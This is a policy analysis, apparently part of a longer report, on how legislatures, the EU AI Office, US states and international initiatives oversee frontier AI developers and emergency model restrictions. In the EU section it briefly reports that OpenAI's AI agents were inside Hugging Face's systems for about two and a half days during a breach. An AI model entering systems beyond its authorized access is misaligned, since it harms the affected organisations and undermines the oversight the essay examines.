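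Responsibility for AI is also split among committees. The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) lists which committee oversees what in a page of small entries. The Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees oversee export controls, the Commerce and Science committees oversee the testing center, and the intelligence committees oversee the NSA. When Kessler referred a question about evidence to the testing center, he was referring it to a body that a different committee oversees.

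Several senators want to solve this with a new committee, but they disagree about its form. In September, Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted a dedicated panel to coordinate policy. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from Senator Gallego's office, describes a committee with members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to recommend laws.

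After the midterm elections, the idea became part of the contest to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority, in which Chris Van Hollen is challenging Chuck Schumer. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper published a letter asking both candidates for a plan on AI and suggesting a select committee to complement the existing ones (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He thought this would help position Democrats "as the party Americans trust". Van Hollen answered with a different design, which combines a bipartisan joint committee with stronger oversight by existing committees, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

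A select committee would belong to the Senate alone, while a joint committee normally draws members from both chambers. A joint committee could question the export bureau, the testing center and the NSA together, and spare officials from repeating briefings. But it could also grow too close to the agencies it oversees. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had unusual authority and expertise from 1946, became such a close ally of the agency it supervised that Congress abolished it in 1977. A committee that deals only with AI would attract members who care about AI, and developers would know whom to lobby. Splitting the work among several committees is inefficient, but it makes them harder to win over.

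The form matters less than whether the committee has subpoena power, technical staff with security clearances, and public sessions. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticise Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's work on AI in private in 2023. Closed sessions can help senators learn without performing for cameras, but they are a poor way to hold an agency to account because voters cannot see which senators failed to ask questions or which questions an official refused to answer. Hickenlooper's appeal to party advantage also risks making oversight easier to dismiss as partisan. The questions of June 18 were hard to dismiss partly because two of the four signatories belonged to the president's party.

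### Inspectors general

Congress also relies on inspectors general, who audit departments from within and report to both the department's head and Congress. An inspector general can read internal records without a subpoena and can protect a whistleblower's identity. This is close to ideal for routine oversight of AI, since the inspector already works inside the department and can hold the necessary clearances.

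President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general on January 24, 2025, and has dismissed at least four more since, according to *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen (Pasternak, 2026). Congress requires a president to give it 30 days' notice and specific reasons before dismissing an inspector general. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but refused to reinstate them because they had not proved irreparable harm.

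Pasternak also finds that the inspectors' offices have lost about 12 percent of their staff since 2024. The Treasury's main office shrank by 30 percent, from 224 people to 156. Six of the first eight inspectors Trump appointed after returning to office had held political or policy posts under him, though a former official can still be an honest auditor. Public Citizen is a critic of the administration, but the timing of some dismissals is hard to explain away. The inspector general for the US foreign aid agency was dismissed one day after warning that staff cuts had weakened checks on aid money.

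The staffing figures do not cover the Commerce Department, so they cannot show whether an inspector there could have examined the June order properly. They are more worrying in the case of the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down a model. That department's inspector general told Congress in March that the department had "systematically obstructed" the office's work and had revoked or denied access to at least eight databases. The office has also lost 12 percent of its staff. If Congress wants an inspector to check emergency orders, the bill should guarantee access to the test records and require the inspector to tell Congress at once if officials withhold them.

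### Scrutiny in the UK Parliament

In a parliamentary system, the official who must answer to the legislature usually sits in it. On February 25, 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister responsible for AI, took 13 numbered questions in public from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The committee also held nine other public sessions and received more than 70 written submissions.

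The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on September 14, 2026. The committee found that many British regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, and more responsibility for the companies that build AI systems. Those companies can currently pass much of their liability on to customers.

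The government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed "with no commitments". The group gave evidence for stronger regulation, so it has an interest in the outcome, and it does not make clear whether ministers replied without promising anything or did not reply at all. The deadline is a convention, and the committee could not make ministers act. British committees can summon witnesses, but they have almost no way to punish those who stay away. In 2019 the House of Commons found Dominic Cummings, a political adviser, in contempt for refusing to appear, but only admonished him.

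Parliament can remove the government, which Congress cannot do. But this is far too drastic for a dispute about an AI regulator, and members of the governing party rarely want to do it. In everyday oversight, Parliament's committees have the advantage of being less tied to party leaders than those in Congress. The whole House of Commons elects most committee chairs by secret ballot, and committee members usually aim for a unanimous report.

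The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, lists serious gaps in the government's powers, even though seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing Labour Party. The gaps include no statutory right to examine models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system.

British ministers therefore have to explain why they lack such a power, while American officials have to explain how they used one. Parliament got a minister to attend and set a date for a reply, but it has not obtained a bill. Congress had no fixed date for a reply to the June 18 letter, though it could have used stronger powers if a majority of its members had wanted to. A legislature could combine the two approaches by writing the deadline into the law that creates the agency. The official who issues an emergency order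 would have to appear before a named committee within two weeks, or the order would lapse.

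## Authority divided among states, the European Union and other governments

A legislature can question its own country's officials, but a frontier model usually has customers in many countries. Several governments may therefore want to decide whether the model is dangerous. The European Union (EU) has a written procedure for settling disagreements on this question among its 27 members. In the United States, the federal government and the states are still disputing who may regulate developers. No comparable procedure exists between the EU, the United States and other powers.

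### How one country's ban spreads through the EU

Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants. These authorities check whether products on sale are safe and lawful. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models that many of those AI systems run on.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone some duties and give the AI Office more responsibility. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendments did not change the national procedure in Articles 79 to 82.

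Suppose Spain's authority has good reason to think that an AI recruitment program threatens applicants' fundamental rights. Article 79 of the EU's AI Act requires the authority to evaluate whether the program complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority must order the company that provides it to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. If the company fails to do so, the authority must restrict or ban the program in Spain and notify the European Commission and the other member states. The notice must describe the program, the breach, the risk and the company's arguments.

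The other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the law treats the Spanish measure as justified, and authorities elsewhere must restrict the program too. If somebody objects, the Commission consults Spain and the company and, within six months of the notice, either extends the restriction to the whole EU or makes Spain lift it. These periods are 30 and 60 days for practices that the Act prohibits.

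Spain's authority therefore has to justify its ban to 26 other governments, including any whose companies built the program. If the ban is disputed, the delay can keep a harmless product out of Spain, or a harmful one on sale in Portugal, for six months.

Two other articles close gaps in this procedure. Companies decide whether their systems count as high-risk, but Article 80 lets an authority check that decision and fine a company that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Under Article 82, the authority can order a company to remove the risk from a high-risk system that complies with the rules but is still dangerous. The Commission then reviews the order.

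Many of these authorities have little to enforce yet. The duties for high-risk systems start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Until then, national authorities can act mainly against prohibited practices and companies that fail to disclose that people are dealing with AI.

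A separate EU regulation on product safety gives a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority restricts its product. In urgent cases the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the restriction.

### Powers over general-purpose models

Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could do serious harm across the EU. A case can begin with an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, a complaint from a company that builds products on the model, or the AI Office's own suspicion.

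The Office can then ask for the developer's documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can consult a board of member countries and then evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the testers can receive the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the testers' work, which keeps the test questions secret. METR and Redwood Research could not require OpenAI to do anything similar.

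If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce it. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. "Request" is a mild word for this, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, it comes to:

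3% × €20 billion = €600 million

A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June never had that status.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the full versions if they agree not to share them with their client. The developer has the same right as other companies to at least 10 working days' notice of a request to restrict a model, except in urgent cases.

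In the July regulation, the Commission also gave itself an emergency power to order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and the Commission must find that the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act. The regulation sets no expiry date for such orders.

The legal basis for the Commission's power to take interim measures is open to challenge. The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention such measures, and they let the Commission adopt detailed rules only for evaluations and for the conduct of proceedings. A developer could argue that a power to keep a product off the market is too important to create through such rules. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it ask for a restriction, and that an interim measure only lets it do so sooner. An amendment to the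 Act would remove the doubt and could add an expiry date.

A developer can challenge a binding Commission decision in the EU's courts, normally within two months. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It has less power over a recall, where it can decide only whether the Commission acted lawfully, and on complex technical questions EU judges usually look only for a clear error. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision, but a judge can suspend it in an urgent case.

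### The Office's new responsibility for AI systems

The July amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model. ChatGPT falls into this group because OpenAI makes both the product and the model. National authorities still supervise a travel agency's chatbot that runs on the same model. The Office also supervises AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates these powers to August 2.

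For these systems, the Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if necessary. A national judge may check that a search is not arbitrary or excessive, but only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision was lawful. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on a company that obstructs it.

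The articles on models contain no comparable power to search premises. The power over systems also stops at the EU's border, and the largest American developers do most of their research in the United States. An inspector in Dublin could question a developer's local staff but might find no one who had worked on the model's safeguards.

### What the Office has done since August

The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on AI models since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) and covered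 cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The Office also opened separate channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

On September 11 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A month later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the EU AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot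 Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the summer's incidents with AI agents, and that the Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. By early December the Office was not publicly known to have fined a developer or restricted a model.

Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which could cover OpenAI's unreleased prototype. The exemption would be less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the Hugging Face breach, if OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market. Euractiv had earlier reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under the Act, but California's emergency office concluded that it did not have to be reported there.

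### AI agents and the division of work

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits a fixed product with one responsible maker better than an agent assembled from several companies' parts. A Dutch company might build a recruitment agent on an American developer's model and connect it to a third company's email tool. A national authority would supervise the agent, and the AI Office would supervise the model. The email tool's maker may be neither a model developer nor a system provider under the Act, so if the agent sent applicants' files to strangers, the authorities would depend largely on that maker's contract with the Dutch company.

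A provider must report a serious incident when it can establish a causal link to its own system or model. But the cause may lie in how the parts interacted, and each company has only some of the records, so each may have a reason not to report. National authorities must respond to a serious incident involving a high-risk system, while the Commission can choose whether to act on one involving a model.

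The July amendment helps where one company makes both the model and the agent, because a single office can then examine both, but it does little for the recruitment agent. A national authority that wants the Office to act against a system the Office supervises may also have to wait up to four months to learn whether it will, whereas OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days.

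People harmed by an AI system cannot sue under the Act. They can complain to an authority, which must take the complaint into account, or sue under other laws, such as data protection law. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that enforcement depends almost entirely on the authorities. That dependence makes the Office's staffing and independence especially important.

### Inside the Commission

The Office is legally part of the Commission, so it cannot be independent of it. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, every reference to the Office is a reference to the Commission. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which gives the Office more distance from elected leaders than the American testing center has from the White House. But the Commission also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the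 United States, so the officials who would recall an American model belong to an institution that may be negotiating tariffs with the American government at the same time.

Another weakness is that the European Commission's AI Office has too few safety staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. METR, which tests for a narrower set of dangers, has 30. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for developers wanted the safety unit to have 100.

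The Office's low pay makes hiring difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues put its base salaries for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. Leading developers in Europe pay such staff $241,000 to $422,000, excluding shares. It is also unclear where the Office will get the computing power for large evaluations. The July amendment provides for "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

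Members of the European Parliament can question the Commission about all this, and it must reply. The staffing figures became public through such a reply from Virkkunen. Parliament can also hold hearings, set up a committee of inquiry into breaches of EU law, and refuse to approve how the Commission spent its budget. When the Commission uses delegated powers to change parts of the Act, such as the thresholds for systemic risk, Parliament or the member governments can block the change within three months. They can also take those powers away.

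None of this lets Parliament reverse a decision about a particular model. Its strongest sanction is a vote of censure, which needs two-thirds of the votes cast and would force the whole Commission to resign. Parliament has never passed one and is unlikely to do so over one mistaken recall. In practice, it can embarrass the commissioner responsible or cut the budget of an office that critics already consider too small.

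### What three American states require

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that California and New York base their main duties on the developer's size instead of classifying each system by its use. Both states set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. A size threshold is simpler to apply to agents, but it misses a small company with a very capable agent.

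| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules on models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Who receives incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
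| Annual independent audit | No | No | No, though the code often calls for outside evaluators |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Can the office stop a model? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Developers write the safety frameworks they publish, but an auditor can contradict their account of their safeguards. The audit requirement does not add a power to take a model offline.

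The state penalties are small for the companies they cover. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, while it would need 11 days to earn the EU's maximum fine. The state laws therefore work mainly through publicity. A developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not follow it. To stop a model, a state would have to persuade a judge to issue an injunction under an older law, such as a consumer protection law.

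California requires large developers to regularly send its emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state can therefore learn about a prototype that never goes on sale, at least if its developer has assessed it. The EU may miss the danger from such a prototype.

### The dispute over preemption

Under the constitutional doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order. In December 2025 Trump instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Earlier that year the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. In Congress, a June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state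 laws for three years, while a November 2026 outline from Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy would let states go further than federal law.

Supporters of preemption argue that a developer sells the same model in every state and cannot build 50 versions, so the strictest state would in effect regulate the whole country, including people who cannot vote for its legislators. This argument would be strong if one state ordered a developer to retrain a model, but it is weaker against the present laws. All three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, and a developer can meet both California's and New York's ordinary deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

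Opponents reply that Congress has not passed a comprehensive law to replace the state ones. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, while federal law did not require a report. State officials also do not answer to the president, so they can ask why the federal government has spared a favored company. However, they are poorly placed to judge classified evidence, and a state attorney general who wants to become governor may choose targets for political reasons.

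The most important choice is whether federal law sets a minimum or a maximum. A federal minimum would let Illinois keep its audits, while a maximum would abolish them even if no federal agency did any. California offers a compromise for incident reports by letting its emergency office accept compliance with a federal rule at least as strict as the state's. Congress could adopt the same principle and override a state duty only once an equivalent federal one is in force. It could also let only the federal government order a model shut down, since one state's order could affect the whole country, and still let states collect reports and punish false statements.

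### Users without a forum

Washington and the states at least disagree under one constitution. Foreign users who lost access to Fable 5 in June had no such common authority with the US government, and their own governments could not question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as a legislature could.

European law does not fill this gap. A hospital in Lyon can tell the AI Office that a developer has broken the AI Act, but the Act does not require a developer to keep selling its model. France or the EU could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the United States has broken its trade commitments. But the WTO's agreement on services has an exception for national security, and the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019. Only governments can bring WTO cases, which take far longer than the 18 days the June restrictions lasted.

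If the Commission recalled an American model, the developer could sue in the EU courts in Luxembourg, but most of its customers could not. Those courts generally hear a challenge to a decision addressed to someone else only if it affects the claimant directly and individually, and customers usually can't meet that test because thousands of others are in the same position. The developer might also find it easier to change or withdraw the model worldwide than to maintain a European version, in which case a user in Brazil would lose a feature because of the Commission's decision.

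Countries without a frontier developer can do little on their own to respond. Even if they have a body that tests models, like those Schwab and colleagues studied, they cannot make a foreign government explain why a model has disappeared.

The EU's safeguard procedure suggests a partial remedy. Allied governments could agree to notify one another within a day of restricting a model used in the others' territory, give their reasons, and answer objections within a few weeks. The government that issued the order would still make the final decision, and it could send sensitive evidence through existing intelligence channels. Such an agreement would not have restored Fable 5 any sooner, but it would have made the Commerce Department give allies its reasons and tell them whether hospitals and other essential services could have an exception.

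### The Manchester Compact, the Paris Call and the UN proposal

In November 2026 three initiatives promised more international oversight of AI, but none has yet created a forum that can question a government or developer.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, is the only one that already has signatories. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Each company can decide for itself when testing is appropriate. The alerts could still help a government learn of a dangerous flaw before its own hospitals encounter it.

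UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact on November 30. The Prime Minister's Office says it would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the plan wider reach than the Paris Call, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, so Britain would be asking others to accept independent checks while its own regulators had no statutory right to examine a model.

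On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He cannot create an oversight body alone, and its authority would depend on the powers governments gave it. The UN's existing 40-member scientific panel on AI can assess published evidence but cannot inspect developers or demand their records.

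| Initiative | Can a new body question a government or developer? | Can it bind one? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | No; signatories promise to share alerts | No |
| Manchester Compact | Not as proposed; it is unclear who would carry out the independent checks | No |
| UN proposal | Possibly, if governments agree on independent oversight | Only if they also agree to a treaty or something similar |

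The International Atomic Energy Agency shows what a stronger body would need. Countries accept its inspectors by treaty, and its board can report violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. An AI inspector would have a harder job because a copied model is much easier to hide than a reactor. The United States and China could agree to let an international body question them and their companies, but either country could veto Security Council sanctions against itself.
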